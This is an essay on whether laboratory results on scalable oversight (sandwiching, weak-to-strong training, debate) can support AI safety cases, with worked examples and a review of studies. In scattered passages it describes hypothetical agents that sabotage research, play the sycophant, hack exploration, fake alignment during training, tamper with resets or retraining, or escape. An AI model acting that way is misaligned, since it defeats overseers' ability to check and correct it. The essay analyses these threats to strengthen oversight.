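# Can laboratory results on scalable oversight serve as evidence in safety cases?

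## Background: oversight experiments and safety cases

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker judge give accurate feedback on the work of a more capable AI system. The judge may be a person or a smaller model, and developers use its verdicts as feedback in training or as a check on the output. Machine learning researchers study these methods mostly with questions whose answers somebody already knows. A safety case is a document that argues step by step, from evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers developed safety cases for reactors, aircraft and railways. AI companies now plan to write them for their most capable systems, and results on oversight are an obvious thing to cite.

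### The supervision problem

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written largely at the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works for twelve hours in an offline data centre, does what would take a person one to two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. A reviewer at the company has to decide whether to accept it. Suppose the result rests on several thousand lines of code, in an unfamiliar style, for an experiment the reviewer would not have thought of. He can run the code and see that the plots look sensible, but he cannot tell from them whether an odd choice in how the code splits the data produced the result, or whether that choice was an accident or sabotage. With two free weeks he could perhaps rebuild the experiment himself, but then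 the company would have saved nothing by using the agent.

The human reviewer's verdict determines which results the company acts on. It may also be used in training, because developers reward a system for outputs that judges approve. If a reviewer approves whatever looks right, the system will in time learn to produce work that looks right, whether or not it is correct. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues therefore treat scalable oversight as the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback in training when human judges have limited skill and time.

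An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure by which a judge evaluates the output of a stronger system. In the reviewer's case, a second model might go through the code and point him to the suspicious line. To test whether this helps him decide correctly more often, an experimenter needs ground truth, meaning independently known correct answers against which to score the judge. The reviewer needs help because nobody has such answers for his actual job, so the experimenter has to build a stand-in for his situation in which somebody knows the answer.

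### Three families of experiment

In a sandwiching experiment, non-expert judges use a model to answer questions or assess work that they could not manage alone, and they have to decide which of the model's statements to believe. Experts provide the ground truth, either by scoring the results or by writing the answer key. The experiment is called sandwiching because the model's ability falls between that of the non-experts and that of the experts.

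In weak-to-strong training, a small model takes the judge's place. It labels a set of examples, making some mistakes, and researchers train a larger model on those labels. They then test the larger model against the dataset's true labels, which they withheld from training. They usually report the result as "performance gap recovered", the share of the gap between a floor score and a ceiling score that the method closes.

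In a debate experiment, two models, often copies of the same one, argue for different answers before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. The judge reads the exchange and picks a side. Researchers then count how often the judge picks the correct answer, using an answer key hidden from the judge.

### What a safety case contains

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four components of a safety case: objectives, scope, arguments and evidence. ("Frontier AI" means general-purpose systems at or beyond the level of today's most advanced ones.) The objective defines "safe enough". In the paper's example, the system may have at most a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills a thousand or more people. Because such an objective concerns outcomes, a developer cannot meet it merely by showing that the design follows a standard or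 that the company ran the best available tests. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe.

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) chose a qualitative objective for a safety case, "there is no unacceptable cyber risk", rather than a quantitative one, on the ground that nobody can yet evaluate quantitative thresholds for frontier AI reliably. This matters for oversight results, which are nearly always percentages, because a qualitative objective contains no figure to compare them with, however precise they look.

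The scope specifies where the argument holds: which system it covers, with which safeguards and users, for how long, and which changes require the developer to write a new case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues expect this to be difficult, since companies have so far released their systems for open-ended use and no one can examine every situation that might come up. The reviewer's company has an easier task because it can restrict its case to one agent, one data centre and one kind of work.

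The reasoning in a safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for inspectors from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, defines a claim as a statement that someone can show to be true or false with appropriate confidence. Its example is that reactor fuel remains an intact barrier to the release of fission products during normal operation and anticipated faults. Evidence is the set of facts meant to give confidence in the claim, and the argument explains why those facts suffice. The guide adds a rule that is relevant to anyone who cites an experiment: "evidence has no value unless it is appropriately linked to a claim".

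Claims-arguments-evidence notation, or CAE, lays this reasoning out as a diagram. A broad claim stands at the top, and narrower claims branch out below it until each is specific enough for a measurement to support. In the template by Goemans and colleagues a claim near the top is that the AI system cannot make cyberattackers more effective, and one near the bottom is that the system did not score above a stated baseline on a stated set of tasks. Two kinds of argument do most of the work of getting from top to bottom. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, with a side-claim that the parts cover everything. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about a similar thing, such as real hacking with a test of hacking, and its side-claim is that the two are similar enough. (A rival notation, Goal Structuring Notation, draws goals, strategies and solutions instead; the regulator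 prescribes neither.)

Evidence about AI systems comes mostly from tests because, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) explains, modern systems are too opaque for developers to derive their behaviour by analysis. Safety cases for these systems therefore rely unusually heavily on substitution.

### Defeaters, and an example with four nodes

A defeater is a stated reason why a claim in the case might be false, or why its evidence might not support it. The authors of a case write defeaters into it so that a reader can see how it could fail. For the reviewer and his code, a fragment of a safety case might look like this, with invented figures:

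Claim: over the six months of this deployment, reviewers approve flawed research code so seldom that no unacceptable outcome follows.

In this argument, the reviewers' error rate in a trial stands in for their error rate at work, provided that the code, the reviewers and the AI system in the trial resemble those in the deployment.

The evidence comes from a trial in which reviewers assisted by a critic model judged 500 programs. Company engineers had planted a flaw in 250 of them, and the reviewers approved 12 of the flawed programs.

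Defeater: flaws that engineers plant by hand may be easier to spot than the flaws that the AI system would produce.

The trial is sound, but the defeater casts doubt on the step from its evidence to the claim. Bloomfield and colleagues (2021) call this an undercutting defeater in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*. They contrast it with a rebutting defeater, a reason to believe that the claim is false, such as news that reviewers had already let through code that ruined a major project. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) adds undermining defeaters, which cast doubt on the evidence itself. An example here would be finding that the engineers had mislabelled some of the programs. When someone cites a careful oversight experiment to support a claim about a deployment, undercutting defeaters are the first to look for.

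Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, hold that a safety case is incomplete, and its top claim unsupported, until its authors have dismissed every defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) presents a worked case with several defeaters still open, and cautions that open entries do not prove that the case will fail. Two entries in its table of defeaters concern oversight. One, listed as acknowledged and unresolved, is the possibility that an AI system acts faster than its overseers can respond, even if it is bad at hiding. The other concerns a warrant of "oversight equivalence", which the authors withdrew because the original substitution lacked evidence. The reviewer's example also rests on a substitution and would need the same scrutiny.

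### From reactors and aircraft to frontier AI

Safety cases began in Britain, and accidents shaped them. A fire at the Windscale plutonium works in 1957 led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate, according to NEI Magazine's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, write that the nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. An Act of that year still governs site licences, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* cite the standard licence condition requiring operators to produce an adequate safety case for their operations. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, assurance had long meant compliance with design rules. Buhl, Sett and colleagues describe how accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited that approach,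 because a company could follow every rule without examining the safety of its system as a whole.

The Ministry of Defence also adopted safety cases, and the definition used in most of the AI literature comes from one of its standards. The best-known failure of a safety case also occurred in defence. On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel reached a hot pipe, and all fourteen people on board died. Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, discussed the aircraft's safety case in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). He recalled that the manufacturer had written it without involving the crews and engineers who operated the aircraft, and that 40 per cent of the risks, including the fatal one, remained open or without proper mitigation. He called the result "paper safety". He thought safety cases were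 invaluable when properly used, but warned that authors who set out to show that a system is safe tend to conclude that it is.

Researchers began applying safety cases to frontier AI in 2024. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues published a general framework, *Safety Cases*, in March 2024. The paper by Buhl, Sett and colleagues and the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues followed, and the UK institute started a research programme on safety cases. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

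Specialists in safety assurance have criticized parts of this work. Feakins and colleagues object that AI researchers mostly try to justify a finished system at release, whereas aerospace engineers build the safety case from the first design decisions and maintain it until the aircraft is retired. They also point out that the diagram by Goemans and colleagues links one claim, that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, directly to evidence with no argument in between. Although this is a small point of notation, the same gap appears whenever a developer puts an accuracy figure from an oversight experiment next to a claim about a deployed system without explaining how the figure supports the claim.

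### Unable to do harm, or trusted not to

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments an AI developer can make into four groups. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. In a control argument, the developer claims that it could not do so given the safeguards around it. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the system could cause serious harm but claims that it will not, because it reliably behaves as intended. In a deference argument, people rely on the word of AI advisers they have found credible.

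Inability is the easiest of these to support. Testers choose tasks that a dangerous system would have to master, train the system to do its best at them, and show that it still fails, ideally by a margin wide enough to allow for a good deal of error in the tests. The argument no longer holds once a system passes the tasks, so Buhl, Sett and colleagues doubted that safety cases would rest on inability in the long run.

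A trustworthiness argument must instead show that a system would not do harm even if it could. Good behaviour in tests is necessary for this but not sufficient, for two reasons that Clymer and colleagues give. First, a deployed system meets far more inputs than its testers tried, so the tests may miss a rare and disastrous failure. Second, conditions change between testing and use. One of their examples is the "sycophant", a system that seeks favourable human evaluations and behaves well only as long as those evaluations are reliable. Tests on work that reviewers can judge would not reveal how such a system behaves when its work is too hard for them to judge.

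Oversight results belong under trustworthiness arguments. A finding that judges catch more errors with the help of a debate bears on whether training rewarded the right behaviour, and so on what the system is likely to do with its abilities. It is not evidence about whether the system can write malware or falsify an experiment. A developer may also use the judge as a check during deployment, which is closer to a control argument. But Clymer and colleagues point out that a control argument relying on a watchdog model assumes the watchdog is reliable, and the developer needs a trustworthiness argument to justify that assumption.

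Evidence is also scarcest for trustworthiness. In 2024, Buhl, Sett and colleagues listed debate and related research among possible future sources of evidence for arguments beyond inability, and called these fields nascent. A year later, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues presented what they described as the first detailed safety case sketch of this type, based on debate, but said they did not think it could yet support a strong argument.

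Suppose that judges in an experiment were right 80 per cent of the time with a protocol and 65 per cent without it. The 15-point gain may be real, but the reviewer's company needs to know how often its own reviewers, with this agent and this kind of code, will still approve work they should have rejected, and whether that error rate is acceptable. The question is therefore what a developer may conclude from a laboratory gain when citing it in a safety case.

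## The argument from a laboratory result to a safety claim

A developer who cites a gain of 15 points in support of a deployment has to assume several things that the experiment did not test. Written out as premises, the argument looks like this:

1. The experiment measured better judgement, and not something else that raises a judge's score.
2. The effect holds for the model, the tasks and the judges of the deployment.
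3. The effect survives when developers optimise the system to win the judge's approval.
4. The residual error rate, the share of cases in which the system or its judge is still wrong despite the protocol, lies below a stated bound with stated confidence.
5. The deployment tolerates errors at that rate.

If all five are true, the errors that get past the judge do not make the deployment unacceptably dangerous. This conclusion does not follow if any one of them is false or unknown, however good the evidence for the other four.

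### Taking the premises away one at a time

In a hypothetical trial, reviewers with a critic model approved 12 of 250 flawed programs. Suppose that another group without the critic approved 60 of 250. The critic seems to have cut the share of flawed programs that reviewers approved from 24 per cent to 4.8 per cent.

The engineers may, however, have copied their flaws from a well-known collection of bugs that more people in the assisted group had read. Memory would then explain the difference, and the critic would not help with new code. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) guards against this by recording what judges believed before the debate. On questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries, human judges went from 41.3 per cent correct to 57.61 per cent, a rise that chance alone would produce about three times in a hundred. Comparing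 judges with their own earlier answers rules out prior knowledge as the explanation, but it cannot by itself separate the effect of the debate from the effect of a second look at the question.

Or the critic may help with the 200-line scripts in the trial but not with the several thousand lines that the agent writes. A result may also fail to carry over from one kind of judge to another. The debate paper reports in its title that people corrected themselves and weaker AI models did not. A company that relied on the human result and then used a model as judge would have no evidence for its own set-up. Transfer is uncertain even for people. Their accuracy on related subtopics rose from 50.56 to 58.43 per cent, which the paper counts as a transfer of the benefit, but the p-value was 1.0, so the data give no statistical support for a rise. The strength of the overseen system also matters. *Debate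 Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) recounts that Engels and colleagues tested oversight in four games in 2025 and found that every protocol succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

The company may also train the agent on the reviewers' verdicts. The remaining flaws will then tend to be ones that both the reviewers and the critic overlook, and the 5 per cent figure will apply to a kind of flaw that the agent has largely stopped producing. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) similarly expect that when AI agents write research, optimising for human approval will concentrate mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

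Without a bound on the residual error rate, the company knows only that the critic removed four-fifths of the misses. That would leave a miss rate of 4.8 per cent if the reviewers started at 24 per cent, but 0.05 per cent if they started at 0.25 per cent. Counting the misses directly helps, but a true rate of 3 per cent or 7 per cent could easily have produced 12 misses in 250.

Even a reliable estimate that reviewers approve 5 per cent of flawed programs does not establish that this rate is acceptable. If the agent delivers 500 programs in six months and one in ten has a flaw, the reviewers will approve two or three flawed ones. The flaws might waste a few weeks of work or put a false result into the safety evaluation of the company's next model.

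The human judges in the debate experiment became 16 points more accurate but were still wrong more than 42 per cent of the time. A developer could therefore have excellent evidence for the first three premises and remain far from a safety case.

### A safety case sketch that starts from the deployment

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues work in the opposite direction, starting with the research agent in its offline data centre and asking what would have to be true for its use to be safe. In their sketch, developers train the agent by having two models debate, with a simulated human judge deciding which one gets the reward. The case rests on four key claims.

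The debate safety case depends on four claims. The first is that training has taught the models to play the debate game well, which technically requires them to be close to a global equilibrium, where neither debater could expect a higher reward from playing differently. The second is that, near such an equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases. The third is that continued training keeps the error rate during deployment below a somewhat higher figure, ε. The fourth is that an agent with an error rate of ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this particular deployment. Honesty here means giving correct answers, so an innocent mistake counts the same as a lie.

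The figure ε′ is meant to follow from a theory of the game, together with evidence that training reached the equilibrium the theory describes, rather than from counting a judge's mistakes in a sample. The theory connects debate with truth through an ideal procedure, too large to run in practice, that would spell out every possible argument and counterargument on a question and put each line of reasoning before a judge. A real debate follows only one line, but its result can be evidence about the ideal procedure's answer, much as one game of Go between strong players is evidence about which opening moves were good. The safety claim requires that debate give nearly the same answers as the ideal procedure, and that the ideal procedure itself be right about most questions. The first condition requires, among other things, that debaters cannot win with arguments whose flaws nobody can find.

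Much of this argument depends on two assumptions. The first, which the paper calls an exploration guarantee, is evidence that the models are not passing up substantial reward by leaving some strategies untried. A debater that never used a certain strong counterargument in training would never be rewarded for it, and so would not learn to use it, even though people would have wanted to hear it. As one possible remedy, the paper suggests freezing one debater and training its opponent further, to see whether the frozen debater's reward falls. It acknowledges that its authors do not know how to get a robust guarantee. Commenting on a forum version of the paper that UK AISI published, one reader argued that a universal solution would be almost as hard as the alignment problem itself, because it would amount to making a system reveal anything it knows that people could verify.

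The authors also assume good human input, meaning that the judges, or the model that simulates them, reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions they face. Random errors average out over training, but a debater can learn to exploit systematic ones. Another commenter worried that debaters would steer judges towards kinds of questions no one had considered before, which people answer in confusion or need a long time to think about. A member of the team broadly agreed, and hoped for protocols that report uncertainty when the questions stray too far from those people usually get right. Such protocols would protect the judges but leave some questions unanswered.

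### Low-stakes and high-stakes deployment

A deployment is low-stakes if a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. Buhl and colleagues use Paul Christiano's definition, in which ρ is the most damage a single decision can do and k is the number of decisions before the next round of retraining. The most damage possible between two rounds is then roughly ρk, which has to be small compared with everything at stake.

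In the sketch, every answer and action of the agent goes to debate, and the developers retrain the agent every k steps. The finished research paper must also be judged true in each of n separate debates before anyone uses it. If the training signal were perfect, the total loss over T decisions would grow no faster than ρk√T, up to a constant factor, so the loss per decision would shrink as the deployment went on. An imperfect signal adds a term of ρε′T, or ρε′ per decision, which stays the same however long the training continues. Retraining can make up for unfamiliar situations but not for systematic errors in the judge's verdicts.

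To decide whether the deployment can tolerate the remaining errors, the authors make the worst-case assumption that each one is deliberate sabotage. They argue that spoiling a research paper takes some minimum number of bad actions, Z, and that the agent cannot take that many in one job. In an invented example, an agent that takes 2,000 actions per job at an error rate of 0.5 per cent takes ten bad ones on average. The deployment can tolerate that rate if Z is 40 but not if Z is eight.

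Over a hundred jobs, the same average rate permits a thousand bad actions, and if most of them fell in one job, that job would have far more than 40. The argument therefore requires that the agent cannot coordinate across jobs, which is why the developers reset the data centre after each one. The paper lists the ways this could fail as defeaters: the agent might interfere with the reset, or successive runs might coordinate without contact because they share the same underlying model.

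In a high-stakes deployment a single decision can be catastrophic, so the claim about tolerance fails by definition. The claim about drift fails too, because retraining comes only after the first mistake has done its damage. The developer would need direct evidence that the agent was not faking good behaviour in training, which is much harder to get. Buhl and colleagues hope to apply similar checks to candidate actions before the agent carries any of them out, though they are far from confident that this will work. In the forum discussion hosted by UK AISI, one author conceded that the low-stakes claim was itself the weakest part of the sketch. The company might not keep to its own set-up, for instance because the agent persuades people to relax it or tampers with the retraining.

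### The one place for trial debates

The sketch relies mostly on other kinds of evidence: proofs about the game, threat modelling, signs that training has levelled off, and a calculation of how many bad actions to expect. It leaves the evidence boxes for two claims empty. The first claim is that exploration hacking, the deliberate avoidance of rewarded strategies, is the main obstacle to reaching the right equilibrium. The second is that small variations in the probabilities fed into a debate do not change its outcome.

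Experiments in which people judge debates could support only one of the sketch's lowest-level claims, that human judges have bounded systematic error, which is five levels below the top claim. The top claim requires the agent to be correct most of the time, and for that, debate must reward correctness. Debate rewards correctness only if the ideal procedure is mostly right, which requires its judges to assess arguments accurately. The claim about bounded error supports that accuracy, and a separate claim next to it covers whether the model that simulates the judges copies them faithfully.

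Buhl and colleagues attach three defeaters to the trial debates. The first is that results from mathematics and other fields with checkable answers, where experimenters can compare the judges with ground truth, may not carry over to fields without such answers. The second is that, in those other fields, experimenters could look for known human biases but might miss unknown ones. The third is that nobody knows what level of systematic error is low enough, so if judges in a trial erred systematically on 5 per cent of the sub-questions put to them, the developer could not say what this implied for ε′, or therefore for the number of bad actions in a job.

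The same gaps separate the reviewers' trial from the claim about their work. The doubt about unverifiable fields is whether the effect holds in deployment. A system optimised for approval could find an unknown bias, and measuring an error rate does not establish whether it is low enough to tolerate. Most of the case would therefore still have to be made even if the trial debates were flawless. The authors do not think the sketch can yet support a strong argument, and they call the missing exploration guarantees a major gap. But they suggest that several independent arguments, each with flaws, might together make a decent case.

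### How far a result should move belief

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result supports a claim. It is the probability of getting the result if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds someone gave the claim before seeing the result by this ratio gives the odds they should give it afterwards. A result with a ratio of 1 should not change anyone's confidence in the claim, even if the result is precise and others can replicate it.

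Suppose a protocol is initially thought equally likely to hold or fail in deployment. Suppose also that a laboratory experiment has a 90 per cent chance of showing a gain if the protocol will hold. The chance could still be 60 per cent if the protocol will fail, because laboratory tasks are short and checkable and nobody has trained the models for long against the judge used in the experiment. A gain then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which raises the probability that the protocol will hold from 50 to 60 per cent. If the experiment finds no gain, the ratio is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, and the probability falls from 50 to 20 per cent.

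So the success raises belief by ten points, while a failure would have lowered it by thirty. Because the test was easy, a success was likely whether or not the protocol worked, so it is only weak evidence. A failure would have been stronger evidence because a working protocol would seldom have failed. The following invented figures show how other kinds of experiment differ.

| Experiment | Chance of a gain if the protocol will hold | Chance of a gain if it will fail | Belief after a gain | Belief after no gain |
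|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Hard test, with debaters trained to deceive the judge | 50% | 10% | 83% | 36% |
| Small or badly run test | 65% | 60% | 52% | 47% |
| Best of five easy tests | nearly 100% | 99% | just over 50% | 0.1% |

On the hard test, by contrast, a pass is stronger evidence than a failure. A protocol that would break in deployment rarely passes, but even a working protocol fails half the time, so a failure is only weak evidence against it. A developer who wants evidence for a safety case should look for hard tests. The small test provides little evidence either way, because with too few judges, or debaters who argue poorly, the outcome hardly depends on whether the protocol works.

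The last row describes a team that tries five variants of an easy experiment, treated here as independent, and publishes the best result. At least one of the five was almost certain to show a gain. A reader who sees only the published success and takes it for a single planned test will raise their belief to 60 per cent, when it should have stayed close to 50. The same thing happens across a field if researchers publish gains but not failures.

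In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined in this way Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. For each set of test results, they asked whether the results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. The stealth tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model does not robustly show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment. Although these tests concerned inability, the same distinction applies to a debate experiment, which may be strong evidence about the experiment's own questions but weak evidence about the reviewer's code.

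Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues did not publish numerical ratios because the probabilities were too subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the real disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results would carry over. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found the exercise useful because it forced them to think, but did not find its outputs directly useful. That is probably the right way to treat the 60 per cent above as well. Its value is that a developer has to state how often a protocol that is going to fail would look good in the laboratory.

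Bowkis and colleagues think people may misjudge how relevant an experiment is to a safety conclusion. They class this among the tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, and point out that one such mistake could invalidate any assessment that cites the experiment. They add that researchers can so far test alignment techniques reliably only on models weaker than people, so there is no record of past deployments of superhuman systems from which to estimate the figure.

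### Supporting a claim, setting priorities, ruling out a protocol

A result that is too weak to support a safety claim may be good enough for another purpose. To support a safety claim, a developer needs evidence for all five premises and a high final degree of belief. Raising belief from 50 to 99 per cent would take twelve consecutive independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Experiments that share datasets, models and methods are not independent.

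Choosing what to study next requires much weaker evidence than supporting a safety claim. A rise from 50 to 60 per cent can be a sensible reason to fund one protocol ahead of another, since a wrong choice mostly wastes time and money. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes how the UK institute's alignment team uses safety cases to decide what to study. The team breaks a broad claim into sub-problems precise enough for many groups to work on in parallel, some with proofs and some with experiments. Pfau regards both as necessary because experiments alone cannot cover every case in advance, and a proof about equilibrium is of little use without data suggesting that training reached it.

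A result can also count against a protocol, and this is easier to show because the argument needs all five premises and fails if any one is refuted. If a protocol gives judges no help on easy questions, with cooperative models and plenty of time, a developer has little reason to expect help in harder conditions. On the figures for the easy test, two independent failures would lower belief in the protocol from 50 per cent to about 6 per cent.

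The refutation applies only to what the experimenters tested, however. Finding AI judges that did not correct themselves through debate is a reason not to use similar models as judges in a similar protocol, but it does not change the result for human judges. A failure may also result from weak debaters or poor instructions. Before abandoning a protocol, researchers should be able to show that their experiment would have detected a gain if the protocol worked.

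### Do sketches deserve the name of safety cases?

Feakins and colleagues would object to much of this approach. They argue that the record of safety cases in other industries, which AI researchers cite, does not justify using them in AI if researchers adopt the name without the methods. They add that in aerospace, a bird-strike test is only one of many steps in the argument that an engine is safe.

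They want developers to start with risk management, which means identifying the hazards, eliminating those they can, reducing the likelihood or severity of the others, and recording what remains. Somebody must then take responsibility for accepting the residual risk. An oversight result is useful in this process only after someone has named the hazard the protocol is supposed to reduce, such as reviewers approving sabotaged research. The accuracy figure can then help to show how much risk the protocol removes and how much somebody must still accept. Without that work, they fear, a safety case becomes what Haddon-Cave called "paper safety".

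The criticism applies only partly to the debate sketch. Buhl and colleagues argue from how developers train the agent, and in their sketch the training continues during use, so their argument is not simply a justification added at release. They cover hazards less thoroughly, naming three threats (false research papers, malicious code and the agent's escape from the data centre) but working through only the first.

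They would answer that a sketch is meant to expose missing evidence. Researchers can see from an empty box in the diagram what to work on, and Buhl and colleagues report that the exercise formed the basis of the alignment section of their institute's research agenda. Anthropic took the same view of three sketches it published in 2024 for models able to sabotage their own evaluations. It stated that none of the sketches fully succeeded, and that it wanted feedback and help in setting research directions. Feakins and colleagues themselves accept that this literature is not meant to produce documents that merely confirm what a developer believes.

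That is a good defence of a sketch, but not of a document that somebody uses to approve a deployment, and outsiders cannot always tell which they are reading. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues could not establish whether DeepMind's case had informed the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 or was exploratory research. They held it to the standard of a deployment decision and found important gaps, including open defeaters with no explanation of why the remaining risk was acceptable. They recommend that reviewers first ask what a safety case is for and which decision it is meant to support.

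## Sandwiching experiments: what matching the experts shows

A sandwiching experiment puts people in the position of the reviewer reading unfamiliar code, except that experts know the answer. The researchers keep those experts away until the end.

### How the design works

The idea comes from Ajeya Cotra's forum post *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). One of her examples was health advice from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. It had been trained on far more writing about illness than any layperson has read, but it tended to answer like a random internet user because it had learned to imitate one. Doctors could have trained it to do better. Cotra wanted to know whether people without medical training could get equally good advice from it, since everyone will be in the layperson's position once models have more medical knowledge than the best doctors.

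In Cotra's design, the non-experts work with the model first. They may question it, compare several of its answers, have copies of it argue, or train it further, but they may not use anything the experts have said or written. They stop when they are confident that the model is doing the task well. Only then do the experts see the results and compare them with what the model achieves under their own supervision. In a reply to a commenter, Cotra endorsed a strict version of the rule, in which no data from the experts enters the training. If the experts helped, the score would no longer measure the oversight method.

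Researchers can revise the method after each round of scoring and try again. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the aim as a method that non-experts can apply correctly on the first attempt, across many tasks, without expert feedback.

### The first test, in 2022

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, also ran the first experiment on this plan. They simplified it by letting participants chat with the model but not retrain it, and by using an answer key in place of the experts. One task used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects. The other used QuALITY, which asks about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with a limit of five minutes per question so that nobody could read the whole story. Each task had five hired participants, who answered 100 questions with a chat assistant and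 then a different 100 without it.

On the exam questions, participants averaged 57 per cent alone and 75 per cent with the assistant, while the assistant alone reached 66 per cent in its best configuration. On the stories, the corresponding figures were 49, 77 and 67 per cent. Pooling the assisted participants' votes raised their scores to 78 per cent on the exam questions and 86 per cent on the stories, below the published estimates of 90 and 93.5 per cent for experts.

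Bowman and colleagues call this a proof of concept and list six reasons for caution. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, which no overseer of a superhuman system will. The researchers left out the best participant in each group, because these two scored 84 and 89 per cent unaided and so hardly counted as non-experts. This made it harder to observe cases in which the assistant was no help. The questions were unambiguous and probably similar to ones in the model's training data. The researchers did not retrain the model on what the participants learned, or try to extract knowledge missing from its answers. Finally, participants were sometimes very confident and wrong. On 84 of the exam questions, their pooled vote had the highest possible confidence, 99 per cent, but was correct only 81 per cent of the time. The researchers concluded that the results were not strong enough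 to justify using the method where the stakes are high.

### Why the model's own score matters

Suppose that a company's reviewers judge 65 of 100 programs correctly without help and 80 with a critic model, and that the critic's own verdicts are correct on 85. The reviewers overrule the critic on eight programs where it is right and three where it is wrong, and accept its verdict on the rest (85 − 8 + 3 = 80). The gain of 15 points is real, but the reviewers made it by adopting the critic's answers, including twelve of its fifteen errors. The company would have had five more correct verdicts if it had used the critic alone.

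The developer might still want to keep the reviewers. If the eight programs were sound code that the reviewers rejected, and the three were sabotage that the critic had missed, the reviewers caused some extra work but stopped three attacks. A safety case would therefore do better to cite how often people corrected the model's dangerous errors. Overall accuracy by itself is evidence that the people added oversight only if they and the model together are more accurate than the model alone.

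Novices assisted by AI can outscore experts by copying the AI's answers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tests whether AI helps untrained people with biology questions that have dangerous uses, so it measures assistance, not oversight. On the HPCT benchmark, assisted novices scored 0.413, well above the experts' 0.310, but models working alone averaged 0.411. On another benchmark, LAB-Bench, the novices scored 0.422 and the models 0.605. But on HLE, a set of less structured questions, the novices scored 0.278, above even the best model's 0.211.

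People working with AI more often do worse than better compared with whichever of the two is stronger alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments and found a loss on average. Working together improved performance when the people were stronger than the AI and reduced it when the AI was stronger. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports the gain and loss in that analysis as 0.46 and 0.54 standard deviations. Sandwiching deliberately uses a model that is more capable than the non-experts, so a loss is the expected result unless the oversight method prevents it.

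*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update by the same team, again found that people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. The first comparison draws on 1,955 measured effects, but only 171 of them came with a score for the AI alone, so readers usually cannot tell whether the people contributed anything.

### Human studies from 2025 and 2026

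Most later studies also use an answer key in place of experts. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) stays closer to Cotra's plan. In that study, people who cannot reliably check software guide a strong model as it builds software for them, and an independent expert judges how closely the product matches what those people wanted.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tried to repeat the 2022 result with questions that participants were unlikely to know anything about. They recruited 192 people online and gave each four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants could question GPT-3.5, which answered three of the four correctly. Their accuracy rose from 55 to 71 per cent, significantly below the 75 per cent they would have scored by accepting every answer.

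Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the transcripts from 2022. On the exam questions, assisted participants were less likely to be right if they had gone beyond a single exchange with the model. The researchers suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and took the model's answer on the rest. With this strategy, a person and a model can together score higher than either alone without anyone noticing a mistake by the model, but the advantage shrinks as models come to know whatever people know. The reanalysis does not prove that participants used the strategy, since hard questions may also lead to longer conversations. But because they could have, a pair that beats the model has not necessarily shown any ability to check the model's answers.

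In a second study by the same team, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and then spent about twenty minutes researching online. Half of them also got a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Freelancers with the list scored 73 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent, while GPT-4's own answers were right 75 per cent of the time.

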